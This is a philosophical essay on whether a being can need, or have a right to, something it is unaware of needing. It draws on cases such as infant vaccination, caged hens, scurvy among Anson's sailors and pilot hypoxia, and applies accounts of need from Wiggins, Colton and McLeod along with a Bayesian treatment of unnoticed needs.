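# Can an agent need what it does not know it needs? The "doesn't know it needs it" argument about interests and rights

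## What does the "doesn't know it needs it" argument say?

The argument from unawareness is that a being does not need something if it is not aware of needing it. People often go further and conclude that the being has no right to the thing either. They use the argument mostly about beings that cannot speak for themselves, such as infants and animals, and sometimes about adults who seem content with very little. Philosophers have no settled name for it ("argument from unawareness" is a working label), but it involves long-running disputes over what a need is, what makes a life go well and who can hold a right.

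Whether the argument is right matters in practice, because a need seems to give other people a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of John, who has a migraine and needs a painkiller. His need looks like a plain matter of fact, yet it gives anyone with a painkiller a reason to hand it over. If no being needs anything it is unaware of needing, many reasons of this kind disappear.

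Suppose an infant is due for a measles vaccination. Her uncle objects that she can't need it, because she doesn't know what measles is, has never asked for an injection and would plainly rather not have one. People argue much the same about a laying hen that hatched and grew up in a wire cage. She has never crossed a yard or sat in a nest. They say she doesn't know what she is missing, so she doesn't need the space and nobody owes it to her.

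Hardly anyone accepts this about the infant. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, counts vaccinations among the precautions people need even though, with luck, they might come to no harm without them. People disagree more about the hen. The campaign group Humane World for Animals, on its page *cage free vs battery cage eggs*, lists walking, wing-spreading and laying eggs in nests as behavioural needs, but that will not persuade someone who thinks the hen's ignorance means it has no such needs. The reasoning has the same form in both cases, so anyone who rejects it for the infant but accepts it for the hen should explain the difference.

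### The argument in steps

With A for the being and X for the thing in question, the argument runs:

1. A is not aware of needing X.
2. Whatever a being needs, it is aware of needing.
3. So A does not need X.
4. A right to X requires an interest in X.
5. So A has no right to X.

Steps 1 and 2 entail step 3, because if every need comes with awareness, there is no need without awareness. But steps 3 and 4 do not entail step 5, because step 3 is about needs and step 4 is about interests. To reach step 5, the arguer has to add the seldom-stated premise that if A does not need X, A has no interest in X. How plausible that premise is depends on what "need" and "interest" mean.

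A need, in the sense that matters for the argument, is a welfare need: something without which a being comes to harm or its life falls short of an adequate level. The Finnish philosopher von Wright (1982) put it more briefly: a being needs what it is bad for it to be without. A goal need is different, because somebody has it only on account of an aim. Colton's examples are a toothbrush or a friend on the welfare side, and on the other a match to light a cigarette. The vocabulary varies. McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, speaks of absolute needs, which do not depend on anyone's ends, goals or purposes, and David Wiggins of categorical ones. Von Wright thought the habit of fusing the two uses of "need" harmful, and it does harm in this argument too. Step 2 sounds better about goal needs, because people tend to know their own aims. (It fails even there, I should think it fair to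 say of anyone who takes up the violin without realising how much practice it requires.)

A want, or desire, is a state of mind directed at something under some description. A child can want the sweet red syrup and not want the medicine, even though the syrup is the medicine. In *Lacking, needing, and wanting*, Hunter (2023) proposes instead that wanting something is lacking something one needs. By that definition, the unvaccinated infant already wants her vaccination, and the contrast between needs and wants disappears. Hunter presents this conception as new, and the argument uses the ordinary one.

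"Interest" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A being has an interest in X if X would be good for it, whether or not it cares about X. It takes an interest in X if it cares about X or wants it. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, follows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg and explains that a being has an interest in X when it has a stake in X, meaning that its life goes better or worse depending on what happens with X. The infant has an interest in the vaccination but doesn't take an interest in it. Step 4 is plausible only if "interest" means a stake. If a right to X required taking an interest in X, a citizen who never thought about politics would have no right to vote.

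A right is a claim to something and against someone. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, adds that legal rules or, for a moral right, the principles of an enlightened conscience must call for others to recognise the claim.

The unstated premise looks weak on these definitions, because needs concern an adequate level of life and many good things lie above that level. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells James Griffin's case of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment and an extension to their library. The equipment serves their health, so one can call it a need, while the extension satisfies only an informed desire. Yet the scholars value the extension more, and it presumably does them some good, so they have an interest in something they do not need. An arguer could avoid this problem by dropping needs and claiming that a being is aware of whatever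 is in its interest. But that claim is stronger than step 2, since it covers everything good for the being and not just what it cannot do without.

Step 5 also establishes less than people tend to think. Feinberg separates duties to a being from duties regarding it. For example, we may have duties regarding a building that we do not owe to the building. So someone could accept that the hen has no right to space and still think it wrong to cage her.

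### Four ways of not being aware

Step 1 looks like a simple report, but "not aware" can mean at least four things.

- A has no belief that it needs X. A woman sits in the sun every morning because she likes the warmth, and has no idea that her skin uses the light to make vitamin D. She knows what sunlight is, wants it and understands what a need is. Only the belief is missing.
- A has no concept of X. Before George Anson's squadron left England in 1740, the navy issued his crews vinegar, "elixir of vitriol" and a patent medicine against scurvy, as the magazine Distillations recounts. A sailor with scurvy could believe that he needed a cure, and long for one. He could not believe that he needed vitamin C, because nobody yet had the concept.
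- A has no desire for X. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, points out that a person on a fast may be hungry and not want to eat. She may know perfectly well that her body needs food.
- A has no concept of a need or a right. A thirsty dog wants water and goes looking for it, with no thought that it needs water, let alone that anyone owes it some.

Believing that one needs X requires some concept of X and some concept of needing, so a being that lacks either concept also lacks the belief. But a being can have both concepts and still lack the belief, as the sunbather does. A being can also believe it needs something without wanting it, like the woman on a fast, or want something without believing it needs it, like the dog.

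None of the four is the same as being unconscious. R. G. Frey, a prominent opponent of animal rights, grants that animals are conscious and can suffer in a passage from his book *Interests and Rights*, reproduced in the blog post *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008). He denies them only the reflective awareness that lets people see their experiences as their own. So on Frey's view, the hen may suffer in her cage without recognizing the suffering as her own.

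The infant is unaware of needing a vaccination in all four ways. The hen is a harder case. She presumably has no concept of a need, and so no belief that she needs a nest, but whether she wants one is an empirical question. *Animal Minds* (Bell, 2004), a master's thesis in philosophy, proposes assessing animals' interests by which environments they choose and how much energy they will spend to get what they choose. If a hen works hard to reach a nest, it is misleading to call her unaware without qualification.

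The ambiguity matters because the argument is valid only if "aware" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. Someone might defend step 1 using the most demanding sense (the hen has no concept of a need) and step 2 using the least demanding one (a being in real need would surely feel some urge). Both claims might be true, but the argument's conclusion would not follow from them.

### Why would a being be aware of whatever it needs?

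Someone might believe step 2 for two quite different reasons. The first is that awareness is part of what it is to have a need. This constitutive reading is modeled on pain, which some philosophers hold to be self-intimating, meaning that nobody can be in pain without being aware of it. If needs were like that, an unnoticed need would be a contradiction.

McLeod argues that they are not. Feeling pain implies being in pain, but feeling thirsty does not imply needing a drink, because a medicine can cause thirst in someone who doesn't need fluid. A patient can also need dialysis before any doctor has told him so. McLeod is arguing against the view that people know their own needs by feeling them, which he found common among philosophers of need, though he found no argument for it. Even that view would not establish step 2, because it implies that people can feel some of their needs, whereas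 step 2 requires them to be aware of every one.

The other reason treats awareness as evidence of need. On this evidential reading, needs tend to produce feelings and urges, so if A needed X, A would probably have noticed. A has not noticed, so A probably doesn't need X. McLeod leaves room for something like this when he calls a person's awareness of hunger or thirst "indicative" of a need and not "constitutive" of it. But he is describing a feeling as evidence of a need, and the argument requires the absence of a feeling to be evidence that there is no need. The first kind of evidence can be strong when the second is weak. For example, a rash may be an excellent sign of an illness even if most patients with that illness never get a rash, so that clear skin is little reason to think someone doesn't have it.

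The evidential reading also yields a weaker conclusion. Step 3 becomes "A probably does not need X", and a blood test can overturn it.

This reading does have force, though, for an agent that can reason about itself. On McLeod's account, coming to know a need takes inference, much as diagnosis does. Such an agent can start from a feeling, add background knowledge and check whether something else explains the feeling. One of his characters, Bea, is well informed about her medical condition, and when she feels short of breath she knows at once that she needs oxygen. Another, Al, discounts his thirst because he has taken a medicine that he knows causes thirst. Agents like these can also ask a doctor, remember what went wrong last time and answer when someone questions them. McLeod accepts that in everyday cases a speaker is normally a better authority on what she needs than her listener is.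 So a well-informed adult's statement that she doesn't need a drink is decent evidence that she doesn't.

The infant can't do any of this. She would be silent about measles whether or not she needed the vaccine, so her silence is not evidence either way.

Even a good reasoner's judgment about her needs is still a finding about them and can be wrong, so skill at reasoning does not restore the constitutive reading. McLeod notes that Al may think he needs to avoid something that somebody else knows he needs.

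### Who defends which step

The steps have different defenders, and step 4 has the strongest philosophical backing. Feinberg tentatively concluded that the beings who can have rights are precisely those who have or can have interests. His claim is about who can hold rights at all, while step 4 ties a right to a particular thing to an interest in that thing. Step 4 is closer to Joseph Raz's conception, which Cochrane (2007) adopts in *Animal Rights and Animal Experiments*: an individual has a right if some interest of that individual is sufficient to impose a duty on another. Nieuwland (2020), in *How interests generate moral rights*, defends starting from interests against accounts that base rights on the will.

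Other writers concentrated on whether animals have interests. H. J. McCloskey held that rights require interests and that animals have none. Feinberg agreed that rights require interests but thought that animals have them. Humphreys (2011), in *Rights, interests and moral standing*, discusses the later exchange between Frey, who held that nobody had shown animals to have interests, and Tom Regan, who criticised McCloskey's denial. Feinberg also reports an argument that animals have no rights because they cannot claim them or understand when someone violates them. This argument does not depend on needs or interests.

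Cochrane's paper on liberty comes nearer to the argument from unawareness, though it concerns only one good. He argues that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, because they cannot frame, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Liberty can still matter to them as a means, for instance to avoid suffering. His argument rests on what animals lack the capacity to do, not on their ignorance. A slave raised to want only to serve her master still has an interest in freedom, he says, because she has the capacity to lead a life of her own. The horse and the hen lack that capacity, which a being can have even if it is unaware of the good in question.

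The objections and the stronger versions of the argument concern different steps. The examples of breathing, water and vitamins count against step 2 on its constitutive reading. The evidential reading raises the questions of when failing to notice a need is evidence against it, and how far a reasoning agent's own judgement settles what it needs. Anyone who gives up step 2 must then say whether trees and tractors, which have needs of a sort but no awareness, also have interests. The answer bears on the argument's unstated link between needs and interests. A defender might also replace awareness in step 2 with a weaker condition, that nothing is good for an agent if the agent would never come to value it. The dispute over life and liberty is about whether lacking the concept of a good, or the capacities that go with it, rules out an interest in that good. Step 4 raises the remaining question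 of whether an interest is enough to give a being a right if that being has no concept of a right.

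## Why does the argument fail for breathing, water and vitamins?

George Anson's squadron left England in September 1740 with 1,955 men, and scurvy had killed nearly 1,300 of them by the time he returned three years and nine months later. Scurvy is caused by a shortage of vitamin C, which nobody in the squadron had heard of. Step 2 of the argument is that a being is aware of whatever it needs. If that were true, none of these men would have needed vitamin C.

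The officers tended to fall ill later than the deckhands or not at all, partly because they often brought their own onions and marmalade, which contain the vitamin. Their roomier cabins and better health at the start also helped. An officer who ate marmalade because he liked it was meeting a need he had never heard of. When the survivors reached the island of Tinian, where limes and oranges grew, most of those who lived through the first two days recovered within a week, without finding out what they had lacked.

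People knew that citrus fruit treated scurvy long before they knew about vitamin C. In 1747, on board HMS Salisbury, the surgeon James Lind ran one of the first controlled trials in medicine and concluded that citrus juice worked better against scurvy than five other standard treatments. Stephen Bown, in his history of the disease, considers Lind's own theory of its cause as preposterous as the theories Lind criticised (reported in Raizman's 2004 review, *Scurvy*). In the 1780s the physician Gilbert Blane recommended citrus fruit but admitted that he could not say how it worked. Chemists isolated vitamin C about 150 years later, around the 1930s. Hardly anyone would conclude that sailors began to need it only then.

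A defender of step 2 could reply that the sick men knew they needed something. One of Anson's lieutenants wrote that no medicine was equal to a dish of greens. Perhaps he was aware of the need for vitamin C, under a rough description.

Altitude is a harder case for this reply. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, which builds up when someone holds his breath and soon makes him desperate for air. A shortage of oxygen makes people breathe harder, but usually without that desperation. In thin air the lungs go on clearing carbon dioxide while each breath brings in less oxygen. So a pilot whose oxygen supply fails at 25,000 feet may feel well, or even euphoric, while his judgement deteriorates, and he can be unconscious within minutes. Air forces use altitude chambers to teach trainees their own early symptoms, because they can't count on feeling short of air. Unlike the sailors,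 the pilot has the concept of oxygen and knows that people need it, but at that moment he isn't aware, under any description, of needing anything.

Thirst usually warns people that they need water, but Hunter mentions that it apparently disappears after a while in someone who still needs water. If needs came and went with awareness, a man dying of dehydration would stop needing water when he stopped feeling thirsty.

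All of these people lack what they need, but most unnoticed needs are being met. Someone breathing normally at sea level, for example, needs oxygen even while thinking about something else. Colton and most philosophers of need reject the view that he doesn't need oxygen while he has it, because it would follow that nobody ever has what he needs.

### Why awareness makes no difference

These cases are easier to understand once it is clear what it means to say that a being needs something. McLeod quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote in 1958 that to say an organism needs a certain environment is to say that it won't flourish without it, not to express a wish. Feinberg held that if a being needs something, it will come to harm without it, and Wiggins added that this connection must hold necessarily. McLeod doubts that claims about needs reduce to conditionals like these, though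 he agrees that they are related.

Feinberg's conditional, applied here, is that the sailor will come to harm if he gets no vitamin C. It refers to a lack and a harm, but not to what the sailor knows.

Step 2 would fail even on the view that nothing harms a being unless the being minds it. Anson's men minded scurvy very much, but they didn't know they needed vitamin C, and step 2 is about the need rather than the harm.

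Wiggins also held that "need" is not an intentional verb. In this technical sense, an intentional verb reports a state of mind directed at something, as "want", "fear" and "believe" do. Vitamin C is ascorbic acid, so anyone who needs vitamin C needs ascorbic acid. "Want" doesn't work this way. A ship's surgeon might want the substance that cures scurvy without having heard of ascorbic acid. The substance is ascorbic acid, but it would be misleading at best to say that he wants ascorbic acid, because the phrase would mean nothing to him.

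This gives a short argument against step 2. Take a woman who knows that she needs vitamin C but has never heard of ascorbic acid. She needs ascorbic acid, because it is vitamin C, but she would not agree that she needs it. Her need, unlike her awareness of it, doesn't depend on how she thinks of the substance. If awareness were part of what needing consists in, her need would depend on that too. The defender can weaken the requirement again, so that awareness under any name counts, but then has to explain the pilot example.

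The test requires some care because "need" also resists some substitutions. Suppose vitamin C happens to be what the ship's cook dislikes most. It sounds odd to say that the sailor needs what the cook dislikes most, but that is because the cook's tastes could change while the sailor's need stayed the same, not because of anything the sailor thinks.

### Wiggins and Colton on what needing is

Wiggins, in Colton's summary, defined "necessarily" in terms of possible futures. The relevant futures are all the ways things could go from now on, given the actual past and the laws of nature, except those that are not realistically conceivable, economically or technologically, and those that involve unacceptable acts. If unacceptable acts were allowed, nobody would need money for shoes, because they could steal a pair. A person needs X if, for some later time, she has X in every remaining future in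 which she is unharmed at that time. There must be at least one such future.

In March 1741, when the first cases of scurvy appeared near Cape Horn, a deckhand got some vitamin C in every realistic future in which he was well that summer. In some of those futures he ate greens because a surgeon told him to, and in others because he was hungry, but he didn't know about vitamin C in any of them.

Wiggins's analysis gives the right answer for the sailor, but Colton thinks it goes wrong elsewhere. Suppose a woman must turn a key by noon to stop a bomb from exploding tomorrow, and the key is too far away to reach her in time. She needs to turn it. To get that result, Wiggins has to count futures in which she turns the key as conceivable, even though it can't arrive in time. But if those futures are conceivable, so are futures in which the bomb malfunctions. In those she is unharmed without turning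 the key, so on his analysis she doesn't need to turn it.

Colton uses a dentist example to object to the phrase "some later time". A man has a painful appointment tomorrow with a competent dentist. He will be unharmed tomorrow only if he skips the appointment, so on Wiggins's analysis he needs to skip it.

Wiggins's account also leaves out some specific needs. Colton imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. She can fairly say that she needs a large campfire and that she needs warm clothes. But either would save her, so neither is present in every future in which she is unharmed, and on Wiggins's account she needs neither. By the same reasoning, the sailor wouldn't need limes, because cabbage would work too.

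Colton replaces the survey of futures with a comparison between two courses of events, one with X and one without. A person needs X exactly when both of these hold:

- Without X, her life from now on would for some stretch be unsatisfactory, and worse in that stretch than it would be with X.
- Without X, her life from now on would be worse in total.

"Unsatisfactory" means below a threshold. Colton would set the threshold at about the point where people ordinarily say a life is going well, though his analysis also works with others. Both courses share the actual past up to about the time of X, so the bomb works properly in both, and the woman does need to turn the key.

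Some invented numbers show how the two conditions fit together. Each of six months gets a score from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and any month after death scores 0. Because the scores are monthly, the patient in the dentist case now faces a whole month of painful dental work.

| X | Monthly levels with X (total) | Monthly levels without X (total) | Below 5 and worse for a time without X? | Worse in total without X? | Needs X? |
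|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sailor gets vitamin C | 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 (35) | 5, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 (12) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patient skips the dental work | 6, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 (26) | 3, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 (38) | Yes | No | No |
| A captain gets better wine | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 (48) | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 (42) | No | Yes | No |

If the patient goes through with the work, she has a miserable first month but comes out ahead in total, so she doesn't need to skip it. The captain would be slightly worse off without the wine, but his life would still be going well, so he benefits from the wine without needing it. Only the sailor meets both conditions. Reaching these verdicts requires knowing the welfare levels and the threshold, but not what the sailor believes. This fits Colton's remark that people have never even thought of much of what they need.

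Precautions complicate this, since an infant who misses her measles vaccination may turn out no worse off. For such cases, Colton has a second version of the analysis, which compares expected levels (averages weighted by probability). It works for his own example, a bomb with a 70 per cent chance of going off, but it seems to work less well for smaller risks. If the unvaccinated infant has a 10 per cent chance of a month at level 1 and otherwise stays at 7, her expected level is 6.4. That is above the threshold of 5, so this version implies that she doesn't need the vaccine. Averaging how far she would fall below the threshold, instead of averaging her level, might avoid this result. Both methods use the chances of something happening to her rather than her own estimates of those chances, so they can apply to an infant, who can't make such estimates.

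Colton discusses a case in which what someone needs appears to depend on what he knows. A man drinks one of two cups of water and then learns that one of them contained a deadly poison. He would say that he needs an antidote, even if he had unknowingly drunk from the safe cup. Colton answers that if the man drank from the safe cup, he has only a goal need, because he wants better odds and, as far as he can tell, an antidote would improve them. If he drank the poison, he has a welfare need for the antidote, and he would have it even if nobody had told him about the cups.

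*Needs of the mind* proposes that "A needs X to achieve O" means X is optimal for achieving O, rather than necessary for it. Needing is then a matter of degree, since a hammer may meet someone's need better than a heavy screwdriver does. This reading doesn't support step 2, because how well a hammer suits a job doesn't depend on whether anyone has noticed.

### Could needs be like pains?

Step 2 amounts to the claim that needing is a self-intimating state, one that an agent cannot be in without being aware of it. Some philosophers think pain is such a state. If they are right, someone who is aware of no pain in her foot has no pain in her foot, and the same reasoning would work for any other self-intimating state.

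The argument is plausible for pain because being in pain and feeling pain seem to be the same event, happening now. A need involves a comparison between how someone's life would go with X and how it would go without it. At most one of those courses of events happens, and much of it lies in the future. People can work out what they need or hear it from a doctor, but they can't feel the comparison, because it isn't an event. In *Needs as Causes*, Shaw (2024) accordingly doubts that introspection reveals needs the way it reveals conscious experiences.

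The need to be rid of a pain is probably the closest thing to a self-intimating need. If nobody can be in pain without knowing it, then nobody can need relief from a present pain without being aware of the pain. But being aware of a pain isn't the same as being aware of needing relief. A baby with earache is aware of something awful but presumably has no thoughts about what it needs, and an adult with a headache may need ibuprofen without ever having heard of it. So even here, step 2 is false unless "aware of needing X" only means "aware of something that X would help with". In that weak sense, step 2 may be true of painkillers, but it is still false of oxygen at 25,000 feet.

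### Does every need depend on an end?

A defender might still try to tie needs to the mind through ends. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that whenever someone says a thing is necessary, it makes sense to ask what for. He concluded that needs are derivative and that the interesting questions are all about the ends, though he granted that in some core cases the context makes clear that the end is something like health. If he is right, and if ends exist only in minds, then a being without ends has no needs.

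Wiggins replied that "need" has two senses. A goal need can be for almost any purpose, but with a welfare need, the meaning of the word already fixes the purpose as avoiding harm. In his example, as McLeod retells it, a man says he needs £200 to buy a suit. One can answer that he doesn't need the £200, because he doesn't need the suit. If every need were relative to an end, the man could refute this just by naming an end that the suit would serve, such as looking smart at a party. But that would deliberately miss the point, because he has to show that he can't get on without the suit or that his life will be blighted if he doesn't have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a baby that needs a clean diaper, since it would be bizarre to ask what the baby needs it for.

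Philosophers of language have since become wary of the idea that "need" is ambiguous. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, reports Guy Fletcher's objection that the linguistic evidence doesn't support it. On the usual alternative, "need" has one meaning, roughly "must, given some standard", and the context supplies the standard. Shaw thinks something close to Wiggins's view survives. An evil king can truly say "Tom needs to be executed", since the king's purposes require it. But it would be false, or at least very strange, to say "Tom has a need to be executed". On Shaw's explanation, the second sentence attributes the need to Tom himself, and such sentences typically concern Tom's welfare. If so, Wiggins was mistaken to locate the difference in the meaning of "need", but what someone's purposes require of Tom still differs from what Tom needs.

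In *Two Philosophies of Needs*, McLeod (2015) replies to Barry without relying on language in this way. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that whatever a being needs, it needs for something, but he denies that this must be a goal. A goal has to belong to someone, whereas an outcome can simply happen. A plant needs light to stay alive, and staying alive is an outcome for the plant whether or not the plant or anyone else has it as a goal. Anscombe had already noticed why people confuse goals with outcomes. Wanting an organism to flourish affects whether its need influences what you do, but not whether it has the need.

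Barry's view also gives awkward results for infants. If the end must be the infant's own, she doesn't need a measles vaccination, because she has no ends that concern measles. If other people's ends count, she needs it because her parents want her to be healthy, but then an abandoned infant whom nobody wanted to live would not need milk. Some writers on Barry's side seem willing to accept such results. McLeod cites Liss, who held that a man who intends to starve himself to death doesn't need food. Others might take these results as a reason to reject the view.

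Even if Barry were right, step 2 would still be false. Anson's sailors aimed to stay alive and needed vitamin C for that end, but they didn't know they needed it. Tying needs to ends could at most show that beings without ends have no needs, and neither the hen nor the infant clearly lacks ends.

### Is wanting just lacking what one needs?

So far the difference between wanting and needing has been that wants depend on how people think of things and needs don't. Hunter proposes that wanting is just lacking what one needs, which would remove that difference. He holds that what a thing needs depends on what being a good thing of its kind requires, so a thirsty geranium wants water and a rusting gear wants oil. He takes encouragement from an older use of "want", as in a dictionary's mention of Victorian houses "in want of repair", but doesn't offer it as an argument.

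On this view, a person can be as ignorant of her wants as of her needs. Hunter's example is Sarah, who is short of protein and doesn't know it. Lacking protein has no particular feel. Hunter says she still wants protein, although she has no disposition to go and get any. The substitution test would then no longer separate wanting from needing. In the standard example, Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta but doesn't want to marry his mother, who is Jocasta. Hunter replies that Oedipus only thinks he doesn't want to marry his mother, and that people can be wrong about what they want.

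If Hunter is right, a being that lacks what it needs always wants it. Anson's deckhands, for example, wanted the vitamin C they lacked. The argument that a being doesn't need a thing because it doesn't want it then has a new problem, because its premise is false whenever the need is unmet.

Using "want" this way creates difficulties. People seem to want plenty of things they don't need, and Hunter has to explain these cases one by one. Someone who wants another scoop of ice cream, for example, needs a little joy, and ice cream is one way to get it. Some state also leads that person to go to the freezer. Most philosophers call that state wanting, while Hunter explains the behaviour by what people believe they want. He is somewhat attracted to the idea that "want" has several uses and that he is describing only one of them. That seems the safer conclusion, and it lets anyone who finds the ordinary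 contrast between wants and needs useful keep it. But it doesn't support step 2, because in the sense of "want" that Hunter describes, neither wants nor needs require awareness.

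## When is not noticing a need evidence that there is none?

On the evidential reading of step 2, failing to notice a need is evidence against having it only to the extent that the person would have noticed the need if they had it. Suppose a carpenter handles rough planks all morning and his hands feel fine at noon. He has good reason to think he doesn't need tweezers, because he would probably have felt a splinter by now. Feeling fine is much weaker evidence that he doesn't need more vitamin D, since people can run short of it for months without feeling anything in particular.

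Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let N be the hypothesis that someone has a certain unmet need, and U the observation that he has noticed nothing. Then:

P(N | U) / P(not N | U) = [P(N) / P(not N)] × [P(U | N) / P(U | not N)]

The left-hand side is the odds that he has the need, given that he has noticed nothing. The first bracket on the right is the odds before anyone asked how he felt. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often people with the need notice nothing, divided by how often people without it notice nothing. Noticing nothing is strong evidence against the need if this ratio is far below 1, and no evidence at all if it is 1.

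The figures in this table are invented.

| | Splinter | Vitamin deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the need beforehand | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of noticing nothing if the need is there | 5% | 98% |
| Chance of noticing nothing if it isn't | 99% | 99% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Chance of the need after noticing nothing | 2.1% | 29.8% |

Out of 1,000 carpenters like this one, 300 have a splinter, and 15 of those feel nothing. Of the 700 without a splinter, 693 feel nothing. So 15 of the 708 who feel nothing have a splinter, and feeling nothing lowers the chance of a splinter from 30% to about 2%. If 300 have the deficiency instead, 294 of them feel nothing, as do 693 of the 700 without it. So 294 of the 987 who feel nothing have the deficiency, and feeling nothing lowers the chance of it only from 30% to about 29.8%.

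The starting odds matter too. Suppose a colleague saw the plank split under the carpenter's palm, making the initial chance of a splinter 95%. Feeling nothing would lower that chance only to about 49%, so the carpenter should still check. Feeling fine for a month is also not much stronger evidence than feeling fine for a day. Whatever keeps a deficiency from showing one day usually keeps it from showing the next, so the days are not independent pieces of evidence.

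N has to be an unmet need, because feelings respond at best to what is missing. McLeod distinguishes dispositional needs, which someone has to satisfy every so often, from occurrent needs, which they have to satisfy now. A man who has just woken from a good night's sleep isn't sleepy, but he still needs sleep in the dispositional sense. Similarly, a well-fed dog's lack of interest in food isn't evidence that dogs don't need it.

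The likelihood ratio for the infant's silence about measles is exactly 1. The same is true of the caged hen if "unaware" means she has no belief that she needs a nest or litter. But if it means she has no urge towards them, the ratio might be well below 1, depending on how closely a hen's urges follow her needs, which only experiments can settle.

### Thirst as a symptom

The carpenter can't find out by introspection that people notice splinters 95% of the time. He has to learn it from past cases or from somebody who knows. Several philosophers have thought there is a more direct way to know one's own needs. In passages that McLeod collects, Alan White holds that one can feel a need as one can feel a desire, and Dennis Stampe holds that someone who grows faint because he needs oxygen may be said to feel that need. Agnes Heller went further and held that all the needs people feel to be real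 must count as real. Lawrence Hamilton described felt needs as strong motivational forces. If people do feel their needs, they can know them as directly as they know their pains.

McLeod constructs three arguments for this view and rejects each. The first is that needs are mental states and people can feel their mental states. McLeod replies that trees have needs but no mental life. The second is that people talk about feeling a need for something, but McLeod regards this way of talking as too loose to prove anything. The third is political. If patients can feel what they need, they are the best judges of it, and nobody can use the idea of need to push them around. McLeod replies that this may make people want the view to be true but gives no reason to think it is.

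His own case against the view turns on thirst. Al, out on a long country walk, sees a pub and says he needs a drink. He may well be right, but McLeod thinks that what he feels is thirst. The thirst, the urge to drink, the belief that he needs a drink and the need itself are four different things, and they can come apart:

- Someone with a stomach injury may be short of water and badly want to drink, and yet need not to drink, because the water has to reach him some other way.
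- Al, with his thirst-causing medicine, can have the thirst and the urge without the belief, and perhaps without the need.

McLeod concludes that thirst is a symptom of the need for water, roughly as pain is a symptom of a disease. One can infer the need from the thirst if nothing else explains it. He calls Al's knowledge about the medicine a "defeater", and Bayes's rule shows why it defeats the inference. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that 90% of people who are short of water feel thirsty and only 5% of other people do. Thirst then multiplies the odds of a shortage by 18. If the medicine makes 90% of those other people thirsty too, thirst leaves the odds unchanged.

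Some symptoms are less specific than thirst. A recurrent pain in the knee may be a sign that something needs doing, but the sufferer can't tell from the pain whether he needs a painkiller, exercises or an operation. A doctor works from the symptoms the patient reports, the signs she observes and general knowledge about which conditions produce them. That knowledge comes from induction. People learned that roses need water by repeatedly seeing them fail without it, and McLeod thinks we learn about human needs in the same way. So a patient learns what he needs by inference or from someone else's testimony, much as other people learn what he needs.

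As soon as Bea feels short of breath, she knows that she needs oxygen, so she looks like an exception. She makes no inference at the time, because she is used to her condition, but she or her doctor first had to infer what her breathlessness meant. McLeod once held that knowledge of a need always involves inference, but a colleague, Richard Gaskin, persuaded him otherwise.

Stampe could reply that the fainting man may feel his need for oxygen without recognising it as a need, just as a child can see Venus without knowing that it is a planet. McLeod rejects this too, but he points out that his account of knowledge doesn't depend on rejecting it. Even if the man feels the need in this sense, he doesn't feel *that* he needs oxygen, and he still has to find that out.

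Al still has first-person authority, but only over the evidence. He knows that he is thirsty without working it out, while other people can know it only from what he says and does. He also has more evidence of this kind than anyone else, because he can notice how he feels throughout the day. This is enough to explain why a listener should normally take his word that he needs a drink. But Al has no special access to how reliably thirst goes with a shortage of water. In terms of Bayes's rule, he is the authority on whether U is true, but his doctor may know the likelihood ratio better, since it is a medical fact. Al therefore has considerable authority over needs that people usually feel some effect of, and almost none over the rest.

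### Salt, thiamine and vitamin D

An animal's behaviour might follow its needs even though the animal can't infer that it has them. In the 1930s, the psychobiologist Curt Richter removed the adrenal glands of rats. Without these glands the body loses too much sodium, and the rats normally die. When Richter offered them salt water as well as plain water, they drank much more salt water than before the operation, and they tended to survive.

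Later work suggests that such a rat need not have learned that salt water made it feel better. *Restriction of dietary protein leads to conditioned protein preference and elevated palatability*, a study of rats short of protein, notes for comparison that rats deficient in sodium are immediately more attracted to its taste, without needing any experience. They are attracted even to high concentrations that they normally avoid. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* describes the change as a reversal, in which sodium rewards a depleted animal and punishes one that has enough. Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, calls the appetite a unique motivational state. Experimenters can produce it with a week or more of low-sodium food, or with a diuretic and a day or two of such food.

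So a rat that turns away from strong salt water is probably not short of sodium. The rat does not know what sodium is, but its lack of interest is about as informative as the absence of pain in the carpenter's hands.

Rats short of thiamine (vitamin B1) come to prefer food that contains it. Researchers at first took this for another built-in hunger, but Paul Rozin and James Kalat argued in 1971 that much of it is learned aversion. The deficient diet makes the rat ill, and the rat comes to avoid that diet much as it would avoid poison. It then turns to unfamiliar food, whether or not that food contains thiamine, and can learn to stay with whatever makes it better. If they are right, the rat's behaviour is a sign that something is wrong with its diet but, like the pain in the knee, doesn't identify what is missing.

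The appetite for protein also seems to be learned. Rats on a diet without enough lysine, an amino acid in protein, start to take in more of it when they can. But the protein study reports that this takes them about half an hour, and longer if they have to tell two amino acids apart. It interprets the delay as a sign that the rats have to learn what happens after they eat, which they don't have to do with sodium.

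Animals may have no appetite for some of the nutrients they need. Experimenters who ran similar tests in the 1930s and 1940s on rats short of vitamin A or vitamin D mostly found no preference for food that contained the missing vitamin. If rats have to learn which food helps by feeling better after eating it, this is to be expected, because recovery from these deficiencies is slow. An appetite can also be for something that doesn't meet the need. For example, people who are short of iron sometimes crave ice, which contains almost no iron.

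Results from rats may not carry over to people, even for sodium. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, cautions that the causal evidence is more limited in humans. It mentions a study of the Yanomami of the Amazon, who added no salt to their food. Their hormones made their bodies conserve sodium, so they lost very little of it in urine. Someone who saw only that they didn't seek out salt might have concluded that they didn't need sodium, when they needed it and had enough.

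The likelihood ratio therefore has to be worked out separately for each nutrient and each species, because animals do not always seek what they need. Rats, for example, seek sodium when they need it but do not do the same for vitamin D.

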